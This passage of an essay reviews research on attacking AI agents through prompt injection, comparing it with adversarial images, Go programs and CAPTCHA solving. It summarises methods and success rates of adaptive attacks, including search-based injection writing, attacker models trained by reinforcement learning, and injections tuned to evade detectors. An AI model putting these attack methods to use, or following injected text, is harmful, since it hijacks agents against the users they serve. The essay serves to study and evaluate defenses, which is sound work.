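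The newest published scores are from July 2025. In the conference version of *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) reported that Claude Opus 4 broke 30 percent of the real defenses and 79 percent of the simplified ones. Several agents together broke 37 and 87 percent. These scores probably understate what models can do now, since the main obstacle in the first round was messy old code and later models are much better programmers. They are also a poor measure of how strong the surviving defenses are, because an agent that cannot get a defense to run has not tested it.

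Some of the defenses had published attacks that the models might have seen in training. However, giving a model the relevant attack paper did not noticeably improve its results, so memory probably explains little of its success. By 2026, automation had gone beyond applying known attacks. *Claudini* (2026) describes AI agents that devised attack algorithms that outperformed more than 30 earlier methods for jailbreaks and prompt injection, although the agents did much worse without those methods to build on.

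### Progress and its cost

Adversarial training has survived all of this and improved. The usual measure is robust accuracy, the share of test pictures that a network still classifies correctly under attack. RobustBench lists a 2018 network trained by Mądry's method at 44.04 percent on CIFAR-10, close to what Mądry and colleagues had reported. As of April 2026, the best network, which dates from 2024, had 73.71 percent. The record therefore rose by about 30 points in six years and then stopped rising, at least on this leaderboard. An attacker can still make the best network misclassify about one in five of the pictures it would otherwise get right.

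Even these figures depend on the quality of the attacks. Another 2024 network scores 75.28 percent on RobustBench's standard tests, which would put it first, but a more suitable attack reduces this to 73.10 percent. A 2021 network fell from 71.28 to 64.20 percent in the same way. Robust accuracy is also lower on harder tasks. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 categories instead of ten, the best network on RobustBench has a robust accuracy of only 42.66 percent.

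Robust networks make more mistakes on ordinary pictures. The leading robust network on CIFAR-10 gets 93.68 percent of unaltered pictures right, compared with 99.5 percent for the best ordinary classifier, according to *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026). The robust network therefore makes about twelve times as many errors when nobody is attacking it. Part of this difference comes from the design of the networks. When Bunzel compared robust networks only with ordinary ones of the same design, the average loss in accuracy was 7.9 percentage points on CIFAR-10, 14.0 on CIFAR-100 and 8.5 on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs. These averages include many older networks, and the best recent ones lose less.

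Networks with mathematically proven robustness lose even more accuracy. One 2020 network on RobustBench is proven to resist every allowed change on 32.24 percent of the test pictures, but it classifies only 44.73 percent correctly without any attack.

Adversarial training also takes a lot of computing power. With a seven-step attack, each update to the weights takes about eight gradient computations instead of one. The leading CIFAR-10 network has 94 layers, compared with 34 for the 2018 entry, and its developers added 300 million synthetic images to the training data, 5,000 times the number in all of CIFAR-10.

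### Superhuman Go programs

A robust system looks easier to build for Go. The rules limit the moves available each turn, the best programs play far better than any human, and making a program harder to trick should not make it worse at the game.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained an adversary that won more than 97 percent of its games against KataGo, a leading open-source Go program, at superhuman settings. The adversary loses to human amateurs, but it beats KataGo by leading it into a position where a large group of KataGo's stones forms a ring. KataGo misjudges the danger to the group and loses it. The same adversary beat some other superhuman programs, and human experts learned to use the trick without a computer's help.

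*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean et al., 2024) tested three ways to fix this. The first, which KataGo's developer had already adopted, was to start a small share of training games from positions that showed the ring attack. The second was nine rounds of adversarial training, in which KataGo learned to beat the current adversary and the adversary then learned to beat the new KataGo. The third was a new program built on a vision transformer, a different kind of neural network from the one most Go programs use. The attackers could query the program's network on any position but could not see its weights.

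The win rates depend on how much the defending program searches before each move. Tseng and colleagues measured this in "visits", roughly the number of positions the program considers. KataGo is already superhuman at 64 visits.

| Defending program | Adversary | Visits per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, no defense | Original ring attack | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo, December 2023, trained on example positions | Retrained ring attack | 4,096 | 65% |
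| KataGo, December 2023, trained on example positions | New attack without a ring | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, May 2024, with more example positions | Retrained ring attack | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Adversary from the last round | 65,536 | 42% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Adversary trained separately | 512 | 81% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Adversary trained separately | 4,096 | 4% |
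| Vision transformer | Retrained ring attack | 65,536 | 78% |

All three defended programs still lost to new adversaries, and most of the successful attacks were variations on the ring. A human who understands the trick can handle the variations easily, but KataGo learned to defend against only particular versions of it. In each of the nine rounds, KataGo, playing at 256 visits, soon won more than 95 percent of its games against the adversary it was training on. The next adversary usually beat it with a ring of a slightly different size, position or interior.

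The training made attacks harder. The separately trained adversary hardly ever won when KataGo had 4,096 visits, whereas the original attack won almost every game against the undefended program at that setting. The adversary from the last round did better but won fewer than half of its games at the highest search setting.

Which side needed less computation depends on whether KataGo's original training is counted. With that training included, the separately trained adversary used less than 5 percent as much computation as the KataGo it was attacking, and the last adversary of the nine rounds used 26 percent. During the nine rounds themselves, however, finding new attacks took 18 times as much computation as defending against them. Tseng and colleagues concluded that the balance favors attackers, but also that defending against any fixed attack takes little computation. They suggested that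 a developer with faster ways to find varied attacks might be able to train a system against enough of them to make it fully robust. With evidence from only nine rounds, it is hard to estimate even roughly how many rounds that would take.

### How far the comparison holds

The biggest difference from prompt injection is that image researchers can define S, the set of changes an attacker may make. A change is allowed if it keeps every pixel value within 8 of the original, and no allowed change should alter the picture's label. Nobody has a similar rule for injected text, since an attacker can write anything at any length. Without one, a developer who trains an agent against automated attacks cannot measure how close those attacks come to the worst case, as Mądry and colleagues tried to do for images with 100,000 starting points. This makes training harder and a good test result less reassuring.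 Real attackers of image classifiers do not have to respect the limit of 8 either, so the 73.71 percent figure measures robustness under rules that somewhat favor the defender.

Gradients help attackers less with text than with images. An attacker can move a pixel value slightly in a harmful direction but can only replace a word with another word, so gradients give rougher guidance even with white-box access, and attackers without that access get no gradients at all. Attackers using prompt injection also usually have a more demanding goal. Any of nine wrong answers counts as a success against a CIFAR-10 classifier, while an injection may have to make an agent send one particular file to one particular address.

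These obstacles may partly explain why simple injections now do badly against recent models. *AgentDyn* (2026) reports that three standard injection templates succeeded at most 0.4 percent of the time against OpenAI's GPT-5 mini, and that attacks the researchers adapted by hand raised this to only 2.1 percent. It concludes that attacks currently lag behind defenses. If so, prompt injection differs from image recognition, where a careful attacker could usually break a new defense with existing tools. But a few handwritten attacks are a weak test, and the early image defenses also looked strong until someone attacked them properly.

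Unlike an image classifier, which answers in one pass, an agent can also reason about what it reads. It can notice that a recipe should not mention its user's email, or stop and ask the user. The closest parallel in the earlier contests is search in Go, which had mixed results. With more search, KataGo almost stopped losing to one adversary, but it still lost most of its games to another at 65,536 visits per move. One likely reason is that the search relies on the same network to judge positions, so if the network misjudges rings of stones, looking further ahead may only repeat the mistake. Reasoning should help an agent most when it draws on something the attacker did not control, such as the user's original request, and less if the injected text has already changed how the agent understands that request.

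The attackers in most of these studies could also practice on a frozen network indefinitely, whereas the developer of a commercial agent can respond to attacks. KataGo's developer did respond, adding positions from two of the new attacks to the training data in February 2024. Tseng and colleagues then retrained an older adversary, which beat the May version of KataGo in 56 percent of games.

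## What the history of CAPTCHAs shows

A CAPTCHA is a test that websites use to keep out automated programs, or bots, such as reading distorted letters or picking out the pictures that contain a bus. The attackers of image classifiers and Go programs were mostly researchers, but CAPTCHAs have faced attackers with money at stake for more than twenty years. Those attackers gained from every advance in computer vision.

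### A bet on unsolved problems

In November 1999 the website Slashdot ran a poll on the best graduate school for computer science. Students at Carnegie Mellon and MIT wrote programs to vote for their own schools. Both finished with more than 21,000 votes, and no other school reached 1,000. Von Ahn, Blum and colleagues (2003) describe the poll in *CAPTCHA*, which set out the theory behind the tests of that name.

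Their definition requires that most people pass the test easily, and that anyone who writes a program that passes too often has thereby solved a problem that AI researchers agree is hard. The test's code is public, so its security cannot depend on a secret. They called this a "win-win situation" because either the test works and websites can tell people from programs, or somebody breaks it and AI has advanced.

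Cryptographers make similar bets, for example that nobody can factor very large numbers quickly, but they can switch to larger numbers if computers improve. Von Ahn and colleagues admitted that AI problems can't be adjusted this way, and that many AI researchers expected all of them to be solved eventually.

They suggested giving each visitor several puzzles instead. If people solve a puzzle 90 percent of the time and programs 10 percent of the time, a website that sets five puzzles and requires three correct answers will admit about 99 percent of people and 1 percent of programs. But the number of puzzles needed is roughly proportional to the inverse square of the gap between the two rates. If programs improve to 80 percent, the website needs more than 250 puzzles per visitor to get the same result, and if they match people, no number of puzzles is enough.

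Yahoo was already using a CAPTCHA called EZ-Gimpy, a single distorted word on a cluttered background, to stop bots from opening thousands of email accounts a minute. In 2003, *Recognizing Objects in Adversarial Clutter*, by Mori and Malik, described a program that read the word 92 percent of the time. On Gimpy, a harder version in which visitors had to name three of about seven words, the program succeeded 33 percent of the time. According to the article *Up to the Challenge*, Manuel Blum, one of the inventors of CAPTCHAs, was "impressed . . . and grateful". Manber, a Yahoo employee, said that "with my Yahoo hat on, there's more work to be done". The win-win argument held up in that researchers benefited from the result, but Yahoo was worse off.

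### Paid solvers and the end of distorted text

From about 2006, attackers also got around the puzzles without AI, by hiring people to solve them. Motoyama, Levchenko and colleagues (2010), in *Re: CAPTCHAs*, studied this market by buying answers from eight services over about five months. The services charged $1 to $20 per thousand puzzles. All but one gave correct answers 86 to 89 percent of the time, and the median response took 14 seconds. Workers' pay fell from as much as $10 per thousand in 2007 to 75 cents or less in 2010, as employers moved the work from Eastern Europe to countries such as Bangladesh and India.

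Even a CAPTCHA that no program could solve therefore cost an attacker only about a tenth of a cent. This adds that amount to *c*, the cost of reaching each target, in the earlier condition for when an attack pays. The added cost is enough to stop a spammer whose comments each earn less, but it makes little difference to someone who can sell a fake email account for a dollar.

Software could barely compete with these workers. The owner of one solving service, who had tried writing puzzle-solving software, called it "a big waste of time". Motoyama and colleagues tested a program written to beat reCAPTCHA, which supplies puzzles to many websites. The program solved 30 percent of puzzles from early 2008 and 18 percent of those from late 2009, while people solved 75 to 90 percent. reCAPTCHA changed its puzzles again within six weeks of the program's publication, and the program no longer worked.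 The researchers estimated that an attacker who spent $10,000 on a solver with 30 percent accuracy would have to use it 65 million times before it became cheaper than hiring people.

Motoyama and colleagues thought that CAPTCHAs favored websites because the website produces new material and the attacker has to recognize it, which is usually harder. In most security contests, such as spam filtering, these roles are reversed. They concluded that careful websites had "largely won the war" against automated solvers, though they allowed that a technological breakthrough could reverse this.

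The reversal took about four years. Bursztein, Martin and Mitchell (2011), in *Text-based CAPTCHA Strengths and Weaknesses*, tested a single tool on the text puzzles of 15 popular websites and services. They counted a site's puzzle as broken if the tool solved at least 1 percent of examples, because a bot can try many times. The tool broke 13 of the 15. It solved at least half of the examples on five sites, 25 to 49 percent on four (including Wikipedia and eBay), and smaller shares on the other four. Breaking seven of the 13 required no new algorithm.

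Only the puzzles from Google and reCAPTCHA resisted the tool. reCAPTCHA's were also hard for people, who solved an estimated 72 to 75 percent of them correctly, compared with 89 to 98 percent for four of the puzzles that the tool broke.

The 2011 tool still had to separate the letters before it could identify them, so designers could respond by crowding the letters together. *The End is Nigh* (Bursztein, Aigrain and colleagues, 2014) presented a generic method for solving text puzzles, and Bursztein now warns on the web page for the 2011 work that this method has made its design advice obsolete. Around the same time, Ian Goodfellow and colleagues at Google reached 99.8 percent accuracy on the hardest of reCAPTCHA's text puzzles. Changing the puzzle stopped protecting websites once a solver could learn any kind of text puzzle from examples instead of being built for just one.

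### Image grids and risk scores

In 2014 Google released a second version of reCAPTCHA. Visitors tick a box marked "I'm not a robot", and those who seem suspicious must then select every square in a picture grid that contains, say, a traffic light. Programs solved 70.78 percent of these picture puzzles in 2016. *An Object Detection based Solver for Google's Image reCAPTCHA v2* (2021) reported 83.25 percent, at about 20 seconds per puzzle, which was comparable to paid human solvers.

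*Breaking reCAPTCHAv2* (Plesner, Vontobel and Wattenhofer, 2024) reported that a bot eventually passed 100 percent of tests, often after several puzzles. Its image classifier labeled only 82 percent of pictures correctly, but reCAPTCHA lets visitors who make a mistake try another puzzle. Under the same conditions, the bot needed an average of 2.7 puzzles per test and a human volunteer needed 3.5. The comparison included only one volunteer, and the difference was not statistically significant. The result is therefore weak evidence that the bot was better than people, but stronger evidence that the puzzles could no longer distinguish between them.

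The visitor's history still made a large difference. When the bot's browser had no cookies or browsing history from a real user, it needed an average of 8.4 puzzles to pass a test instead of 2.7. When the bot made all its attempts from one internet address, it passed 20 tests but had not passed the next after about 200 puzzles.

Google's third version of reCAPTCHA relies on this kind of evidence alone. It tracks how a visitor interacts with the site and computes a score between 0.0, for a likely bot, and 1.0, for a likely person. The site's owner decides what to do with low scores. Some real people score badly, perhaps because they are using a new computer, and the owner may not want to lock them out, so many sites still give low-scoring visitors an image puzzle.

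Sivakorn and Gottlieb (2026), in *Robot Visions*, tested this fallback using free models on an ordinary laptop. They started every session in a new browser with no history so that reCAPTCHA would always show puzzles. Their program passed 92.6 percent of 500 live sessions. The median successful session took 57 seconds and three puzzles. On a separate set of puzzles, the same models gave perfect answers to only 58 percent of one type of grid and 43.5 percent of another, but reCAPTCHA accepts some imperfect answers and allows more tries.

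In most of the failed sessions, the program reached the researchers' limit of 20 puzzles. Sivakorn and Gottlieb attribute this to reCAPTCHA still treating the visitor as suspicious, not to wrong answers. That may be only part of the explanation, because failures were much more common in sessions made up mostly of the harder type of grid.

The free models also removed most of the cost, since they took about a second per puzzle and cost almost nothing beyond the electricity. Sivakorn and Gottlieb cite a 2025 system called Halligan, which instead used OpenAI's GPT-4o. It solved 60.7 percent of puzzles across 26 types of CAPTCHA at 2.4 cents each, more than the most expensive human service charged in 2010. They also gave written instructions to Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, which solved 95.5 percent of the easier grids and 50.5 percent of the harder ones, at average costs of 15 and 27 cents. Claude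 was sometimes so slow that the session expired.

Newer puzzles, in which visitors drag a slider or reassemble a scrambled picture, remained hard for software for longer. *Open CaptchaWorld* (2025) found that the best agents performed far below human level on a varied set of them. *HLL* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on ten types of simulated CAPTCHA. The best, Claude Opus 4.6, solved 90 percent of the standard puzzles and 62 percent of harder versions.

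Song and colleagues also ran eight of the ten types with a check on how the agent clicked and dragged. With this check, Claude Opus 4.6's score fell from 88 to 24 percent, and the best model, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 45 percent. Checks on behavior thus often stopped agents that could already find the right answer. Companies have since released stronger models, so current agents would probably score higher on all of these tests. The simulation also left out the risk scoring that real websites use.

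### Why harder puzzles stopped helping

Searles, Nakatsuka and colleagues (2023), in *An Empirical Study & Evaluation of Modern CAPTCHAs*, had 1,400 people solve a total of 14,000 CAPTCHAs and compared their results with those of the best published attacks.

| Type of CAPTCHA | People's time | People's accuracy | Programs' time | Programs' accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distorted text | 9–15.3 seconds | 50–84% | Under 1 second | 99.8% |
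| reCAPTCHA image grid | 15–26 seconds | 81% | 17.5 seconds | 85% |
| hCaptcha image grid | 18–32 seconds | 71–81% | 14.9 seconds | 98% |
| Geetest slider | 28–30 seconds | Not available | 5.3 seconds | 96% |

The figures for programs come from earlier studies with different conditions, so small differences mean little. For distorted text, Searles and colleagues estimated people's accuracy from how often people gave the same answer to the same puzzle. When they ignored capitalization, the range rose to 73–93 percent, still below the programs' score.

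When programs solve CAPTCHAs more often than people do, requiring several correct answers in a row increases the programs' advantage. If people solve 81 percent of image grids and programs solve 85 percent, a website that requires three correct grids in a row will admit 53 percent of people and 61 percent of programs.

Harder puzzles also drive away website visitors. In a study by Searles and colleagues, people's accuracy on hCaptcha, a rival to reCAPTCHA, fell from 81 to 71 percent on the difficult setting, which also had the longest median solving time of any CAPTCHA tested. In a follow-up experiment, 174 of 574 people quit before finishing, even though they gave up pay by quitting. People who met the CAPTCHAs while filling in forms to create accounts were more than twice as likely to quit as people who had signed up to solve CAPTCHAs. Some may have quit because the forms were tedious.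 But ordinary customers aren't paid to stay, and a shop that loses even a few percent of them may lose more money than the bots would have cost it. *Dazed & Confused* (2023), a 13-month study of more than 3,600 reCAPTCHA users, concluded that websites should stop using this kind of test.

A CAPTCHA of this kind distinguishes humans from programs only by the content of their answers. It must admit nearly every human visitor, including people who are tired, elderly or new to computers, so its puzzles must be easy enough for them to solve. Plesner and colleagues write that a good CAPTCHA marks the boundary between "the most intelligent machine and the least intelligent human". Programs can reach that boundary long before they match the best human solvers, and once they do, any puzzle hard enough to stop them also stops some of the people the website wants to admit.

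Websites can instead ask for evidence that does not depend on skill. Besides scoring behavior, they can use device attestation, in which a chip in the visitor's phone signs a statement that the phone is genuine. They can also accept a cryptographic token showing that the visitor has passed a check elsewhere, or charge a small fee. Better image recognition does not help a model get past these measures. An attacker can still buy phones, rent accounts or pay the fee, so the measures mainly raise the price of access, as CAPTCHAs did in 2010. They also exclude people who lack a suitable phone or a bank card.

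These alternatives have another advantage now that people send agents to shop and fill in forms for them. A program visiting a website may be working for a paying customer, so the site's owner may care less about whether the visitor is human than about who is responsible for it.

### Comparison with prompt injection

Better AI helped the attackers of CAPTCHAs much more than the defenders. Websites used machine learning to score their visitors, but the puzzles depended on human eyesight and patience, which did not improve between 2003 and 2026. By contrast, an agent that reads a planted comment is itself a model, and its developer can replace it with a better one. Panfilov and colleagues found that the success of jailbreaks depended on the difference in capability between attacker and target. If injections follow the same pattern, equal progress on both sides would leave the success rate roughly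 unchanged.

In prompt injection, the roles that Motoyama and colleagues described favor the attacker, who writes new text that the agent has to recognize as an attack, as in spam filtering. CAPTCHA designers had the advantage that agent developers lack, since they wrote the puzzles and attackers had to solve them, but they still lost. They could also disable a solver by changing the puzzle, which is much easier than retraining a model. This suggests that fast patching will protect agents only while each new injection takes a lot of work to find.

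On the other hand, an injection usually contains evidence of the attack because it has to steer the agent toward a harmful action, and a more capable agent should be more likely to notice this. A solved CAPTCHA contains no such evidence, since a bot's correct answer is identical to a person's and the harm comes later, when the attacker uses the account.

The clue disappears when the attacker wants something ordinary, such as the travel refund in Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's example. An agent with only the text to go on then can't tell the attack from a legitimate request, however intelligent it is, just as a website can't tell a bot from a person when the bot solves the CAPTCHA perfectly.

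Agent developers also have to let legitimate traffic through. A detector that raises too many false alarms will drive users away, just as hard CAPTCHAs drove visitors away from websites.

Like websites, agents can use evidence other than content, such as whether the user has dealt with a sender before, and developers can restrict what an agent may do regardless of what it reads. But even with risk scores, reCAPTCHA still needed a way to handle visitors with no history, and it gave them the puzzle. Sivakorn and Gottlieb call that fallback "the weakest link in the defense chain", since a bot that fails the behavioral check then gets a test it can pass. An agent that trusts familiar senders and judges strangers by their text would have a similar weakness. Its developer could reduce the damage by letting the agent do less for strangers, but this would also limit what it could do for new customers.

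## Experiments with adaptive attackers against fixed defenses

Developers who propose a defense against prompt injection usually test it on static attacks and report that very few succeed. Researchers have now tried adaptive attacks on most of the common kinds of defense. Their attackers range from contest entrants to small language models trained to carry out the attacks.

### Twelve published defenses

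In *The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025; USENIX Security 2026), Nasr and colleagues attacked twelve defenses of four kinds.

Three of the defenses change only the prompt. Spotlighting marks which text the model should trust, prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text, and RPO adds a passage that a program has optimized to prevent jailbreaks. Three more (StruQ, Meta SecAlign and Circuit Breakers) retrain the model on examples of attacks. Four (Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Google's Model Armor) are detectors. The last two depend on something the attacker is not supposed to know. Data Sentinel has a separate model repeat a secret key while it reads the suspect text, and treats the text as an attack if the model fails. MELON runs the agent a second time with a harmless request in place of the user's. If the agent still takes the same actions, MELON reports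 an attack, since the text the agent read must have prompted those actions.

The researchers had four families of attack and used the ones that seemed most likely to work against each defense. The first uses gradients, as attacks on image classifiers do. The second trains an attacker model by reinforcement learning. The third is a search in which a language model keeps rewriting its more promising attempts. The fourth consists of attacks written by people, more than 500 of whom took part in an online contest.

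These attackers had more help than most real ones would. The gradient attack needs white-box access. The search received the agent's output after each attempt, along with a detector's confidence score if there was one, and could make up to 800 queries per scenario. The models trained by reinforcement learning also received each paper's explanation of how its defense worked. Nasr and colleagues assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power because they wanted to know whether each defense could be broken, regardless of how much computing that took.

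The two defenses against jailbreaks, RPO and Circuit Breakers, failed 96 to 100 percent of the time. StruQ and Data Sentinel failed in every case tested. The researchers ran the other eight defenses on AgentDojo, a benchmark that simulates an agent's work with email, calendars, travel bookings and chat messages. Software checks whether the agent has carried out the attacker's task. The table gives results for seven of the eight on two models, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini. The eighth, Meta SecAlign, is itself a model. The static attack, a standard template that comes with AgentDojo, never succeeded against GPT-5 Mini, even without a defense.

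| Defense | Utility, Gemini | Static attack, Gemini | Search, Gemini | Search, GPT-5 Mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 30% | 100% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 75% | 28% | 99% | 47% |
| Prompt sandwiching | 73% | 21% | 95% | 69% |
| PromptGuard | 72% | 26% | 94% | 75% |
| Model Armor | 59% | 28% | 90% | 56% |
| Protect AI | 39% | 15% | 90% | 81% |
| MELON | 58% | 0% | 89% | 71% |
| PIGuard | 39% | 0% | 71% | 49% |

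Nasr and colleagues summarize the results for the two prompting defenses as a rise in attack success from "as low as 1%" with static attacks to above 95 percent with adaptive ones. The 1 percent comes from the most favorable case, in which Spotlighting was used on a model already trained to resist injection. On Gemini, Spotlighting stopped hardly any static attacks and barely slowed the adaptive search, which needed a median of 14 queries to succeed, compared with 13 with no defense.

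Meta SecAlign is a version of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B trained to ignore injected instructions. Its developers reported a 2 percent success rate for static attacks on AgentDojo, and Nasr and colleagues measured 5 percent when they repeated the test. Their adaptive search succeeded in 96 percent of scenarios. The training raised the median number of queries in a successful search from 14 on the ordinary Llama model to 37, which is a small obstacle for an attacker who can make 800.

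GPT-5 Mini resisted the search better than the other models, and Spotlighting reduced the search's success rate against it from 75 to 47 percent. Nasr and colleagues believe a larger budget would break it too. They may be right, but their search usually stopped improving after 100 to 200 queries, so an attacker would probably need several searches, not just a longer one.

Such experiments can prove that a particular defense fails against an attacker with the level of access tested, but not that every defense will fail. The researchers left out designs in which the agent commits to a plan before reading anything untrusted, because their attacks were bound to fail against those designs in most of the scenarios. The results are also weak evidence of how hard an attack is in practice, because someone who leaves a comment on a web page normally can't see the agent's output or the detector's score.

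### People against automated search

The contest offered $20,000 in prizes for 40 challenges on AgentDojo. Entrants wrote injections by hand and could watch the agent's reasoning and actions as it read each one. On the 29 scenarios that both the contest and the automated search covered, the search succeeded in 69 percent, and at least one entrant succeeded in every one.

That comparison favors the human attackers, since up to several hundred of them attempted each scenario and the search was run only once. Only three entrants tried all 29 scenarios. The best succeeded in 75 percent, slightly more than the search, and the other two did worse than the search. In 2025, one run of a fairly simple search was therefore about as effective as one dedicated contestant, but less effective than all the contestants combined. OpenAI has since compared its trained attacker, GPT-Red, with people as well.

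The contest also showed that a model can resist almost every attempt and still be broken eventually. In the Spotlighting challenge, 43.7 percent of submissions hijacked Gemini 2.5 Flash, while fewer than 1 percent hijacked GPT-5 Mini. A determined group eventually broke both, but a user whose agent meets one planted comment would be far safer with GPT-5 Mini. Without Spotlighting, only 28.8 percent of submissions hijacked Gemini 2.5 Flash. Different people may have attempted the two versions, so this does not prove that the defense made things worse, but there is little sign that it helped.

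### Attackers trained in advance

The search starts over in each scenario. An attacker can instead train a model on many practice scenarios and then have it write injections for new ones. In the earlier condition for when an attack pays, this raises the fixed cost F and lowers the cost c of each further target. But a robust agent rejects almost every early attempt, so the attacker model has almost no successes to learn from. Three research groups have found ways around this problem.

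In *RL Is a Hammer and LLMs Are Nails*, Wen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025) trained a small Llama model as the attacker, using a method they call RL-Hammer. The method needs only black-box access, but their training schedule implies about 100,000 queries to each target. Their main tests used InjecAgent, a benchmark that comes close to a worst case because it gives the agent just two tools, the one the user needs and the one the attacker wants.

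*Learning to Inject* (Chen, Zhang and Tramèr, 2026) presents AutoInject, which works on one scenario at a time, with at most 260 queries for each. It has black-box access, but in the main tests the attacker could also find out whether the agent had finished the user's task, which an outsider usually could not do.

*PISmith* (Yin, Geng and colleagues, 2026) trained an attacker model with 4 billion parameters, again with black-box access. The main experiment used 15,000 queries and 100 training examples from a single question-answering dataset. Yin and colleagues then tested the attacker against the smaller version of Meta SecAlign, which has 8 billion parameters, on 13 datasets, some with short questions and others with long documents. Twelve of the datasets were new to the attacker. A single attempt succeeded 87 percent of the time on average, and at least one of ten attempts nearly always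 did. Fixed templates succeeded 4 to 7 percent of the time. Another model judged success in these tests, and many of the goals were mild, such as adding an advertisement to an answer, so Yin and colleagues also tested PISmith on InjecAgent and AgentDojo.

| Target | Benchmark | Attacker | Tries allowed | Best fixed template | Trained attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | InjecAgent | RL-Hammer | 1 | 3% | 98% |
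| GPT-5 | InjecAgent | RL-Hammer | 1 | 0% | 72% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | InjecAgent | RL-Hammer | 1 | 0% | 77% |
| GPT-5 nano | InjecAgent | PISmith | 1 | 0% | 95% |
| GPT-4o | AgentDojo | RL-Hammer | 1 | 21% | 51% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | AgentDojo | RL-Hammer | 1 | 12% | 26% |
| GPT-4o mini | AgentDojo | PISmith | 1 | 23% | 62% |
| GPT-5 nano | AgentDojo | PISmith | 1 | 2% | 24% |
| GPT-5 nano | AgentDojo | AutoInject | 260 | 2% | 11% |
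| Gemini 2.5 Flash | AgentDojo | AutoInject | 260 | 24% | 58% |

Attacks work much less often on AgentDojo, where the agent has many tools and must choose the right one and fill in every detail correctly for an attack to succeed. Some attacks fail because the agent can't complete the attacker's task. When Wen and colleagues gave agents the attacker's tasks as though the user had asked for them, GPT-4o completed only 63 percent and Claude 3.5 Sonnet only 40 percent. A more capable agent could be easier to exploit in this respect, because it would make fewer mistakes while carrying out the attacker's instructions.

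The low figures for GPT-5 nano also depend on how much training the attacker received. Yin and colleagues first trained PISmith for AgentDojo on office tasks alone. When they added training tasks from a second benchmark, PISmith's single-attempt success rate rose from 24 to 52 percent.

Published success rates for one defense can therefore vary widely. On the 70-billion-parameter Meta SecAlign, the search by Nasr and colleagues succeeded in 96 percent of scenarios, RL-Hammer in 99 percent, and AutoInject in 22 percent. But the test conditions differed. RL-Hammer ran on the two-tool benchmark, the search had access to all of the agent's output, and AutoInject was tested on a selection of AgentDojo's hardest tasks. All three results contradict the developers' figure of 2 percent, but none gives a success rate that a user of the model should expect.

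RL-Hammer's attacks carried over to some models they had not been trained on, but not to others. The attacker trained on GPT-4o succeeded 70 percent of the time against the large Meta SecAlign model and 56 percent against Gemini 2.5 Flash, but only 1 percent against GPT-5 and never against Claude 3.5 Sonnet. No attacker trained without GPT-5 succeeded more than 1 percent of the time against it, including one trained on GPT-5 Mini.

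Chen and colleagues prepared attacks on GPT-5 nano and then tried them on other models. When the attacker's goal was the same across 16 banking tasks, the attacks succeeded 45 percent of the time on GPT-4o mini but less than 8 percent of the time on three other models. In a second test, which varied the goal but covered only eight task pairs, success rates ranged from 10 to 56 percent. One recurring attack pattern worked on up to 70 of AgentDojo's 949 task pairs against Gemini 2.5 Flash. Yin and colleagues tested whether PISmith also worked on new tasks, but not whether it worked on new models.

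**Effect on the user's task.** An attack that leaves the user's task unfinished is more likely to be noticed. Under AutoInject's attacks, GPT-5 nano completed 90 percent of its users' tasks, compared with 80 percent without an attack. Chen and colleagues attribute this to their method, which favors injections that let the agent finish its work. The repeated tries probably helped too, since they gave the agent many chances at each task. When attacks were reused on new goals, Gemini 2.5 Flash completed 7 percent of its users' tasks, down from 50 percent, so many victims would have noticed that something was wrong.

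PISmith used fewer queries overall than the search methods that Yin and colleagues compared it with, and it succeeded much more often. Over 1,700 test cases with ten attempts each, it used 32,000 queries including training, or about 19 per case, while the searches used 44 to 114 per case. Training took 15,000 queries and each case took ten more, so PISmith's total falls below that of the most query-efficient search only after about 440 cases, and an attacker interested in one company might still prefer to search.

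All of these systems need somewhere to put the injection, and in most of the experiments above the researchers chose the place. *MUZZLE* (Syros, Kerschbaumer and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for testing agents that operate a web browser, which automates this choice as well. The system watches the agent do an ordinary task, picks out the parts of the pages that the agent pays attention to and an outsider could edit, and revises its attack when an attempt fails. While developing the attack, it observes the traffic between a local copy of the agent and the agent's language model, but the finished attack requires only an ordinary user's ability to post on the site.

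MUZZLE found 44 attacks across four simulated web applications, with ten goals and three language models. In three of the attacks, text in one application caused harm in another, which testers could easily miss if they examined each application separately. The count of 44 does not measure how often an agent would fall for an attack. *Conartist*, a November 2026 test of agents that operate computers, adapts MUZZLE for comparison, with a much tighter limit of three attempts per case.

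### Detectors and false alarms

A detector is the easiest defense to add to an existing agent because the agent does not have to change. The evidence against relying on one is fairly consistent. Wen and colleagues tested RL-Hammer's injections on four detectors. Two small models trained to recognize injections caught only 16 and 17 percent of them, although they caught at least 98 percent of injections that used a well-known template. A third detector, which looks for unnatural text, caught none because the injections were fluent. The fourth, a general language model asked to judge the text, caught 85 percent. The researchers then trained the attacker to avoid that judge as well. After that, all four detectors missed every injection, and 97 percent of the injections still hijacked the target, a small open model.

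PIGuard resisted the search by Nasr and colleagues better than any other detector, limiting its success rate to 71 percent on Gemini. But Gemini completed only 39 percent of its ordinary tasks with PIGuard installed, down from 74 percent. Protect AI reduced utility as much and stopped far fewer attacks. PromptGuard barely reduced utility but stopped very few attacks. Many successful injections resembled routine office instructions, and Nasr and colleagues argue that a detector strict enough to flag them would flag many harmless texts too. They still consider detectors useful against careless attackers.

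Yin and colleagues found a similar tradeoff when they attacked seven defenses on a small open model. With no defense, the model completed 74 percent of its tasks and PISmith succeeded on 92 percent of single attempts.

| Defense | Utility | PISmith's success per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 92% |
| Prompt sandwiching | 74% | 91% |
| PIGuard | 72% | 82% |
| PromptGuard | 66% | 89% |
| DataFilter, which deletes suspicious text | 63% | 49% |
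| Data Sentinel | 55% | 52% |

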